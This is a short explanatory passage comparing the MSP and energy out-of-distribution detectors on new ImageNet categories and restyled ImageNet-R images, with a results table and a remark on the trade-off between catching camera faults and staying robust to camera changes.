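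Separate scores can also show where a newer detector's advantage comes from. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* tested an ImageNet-1K classifier on new categories from the Semantic Shift Benchmark and on ImageNet-R, which shows known categories in other styles. Flagging a restyled image as out-of-distribution counts as a success.

| Detector | New categories, easy | New categories, hard | Known categories, new style |
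|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.2% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 79.8% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The energy score is no better than MSP at detecting new categories, but it is 6.5 points better at detecting a new style. That advantage is useful for monitoring a camera for faults, but it is a drawback when the system needs to keep working after a change of camera.
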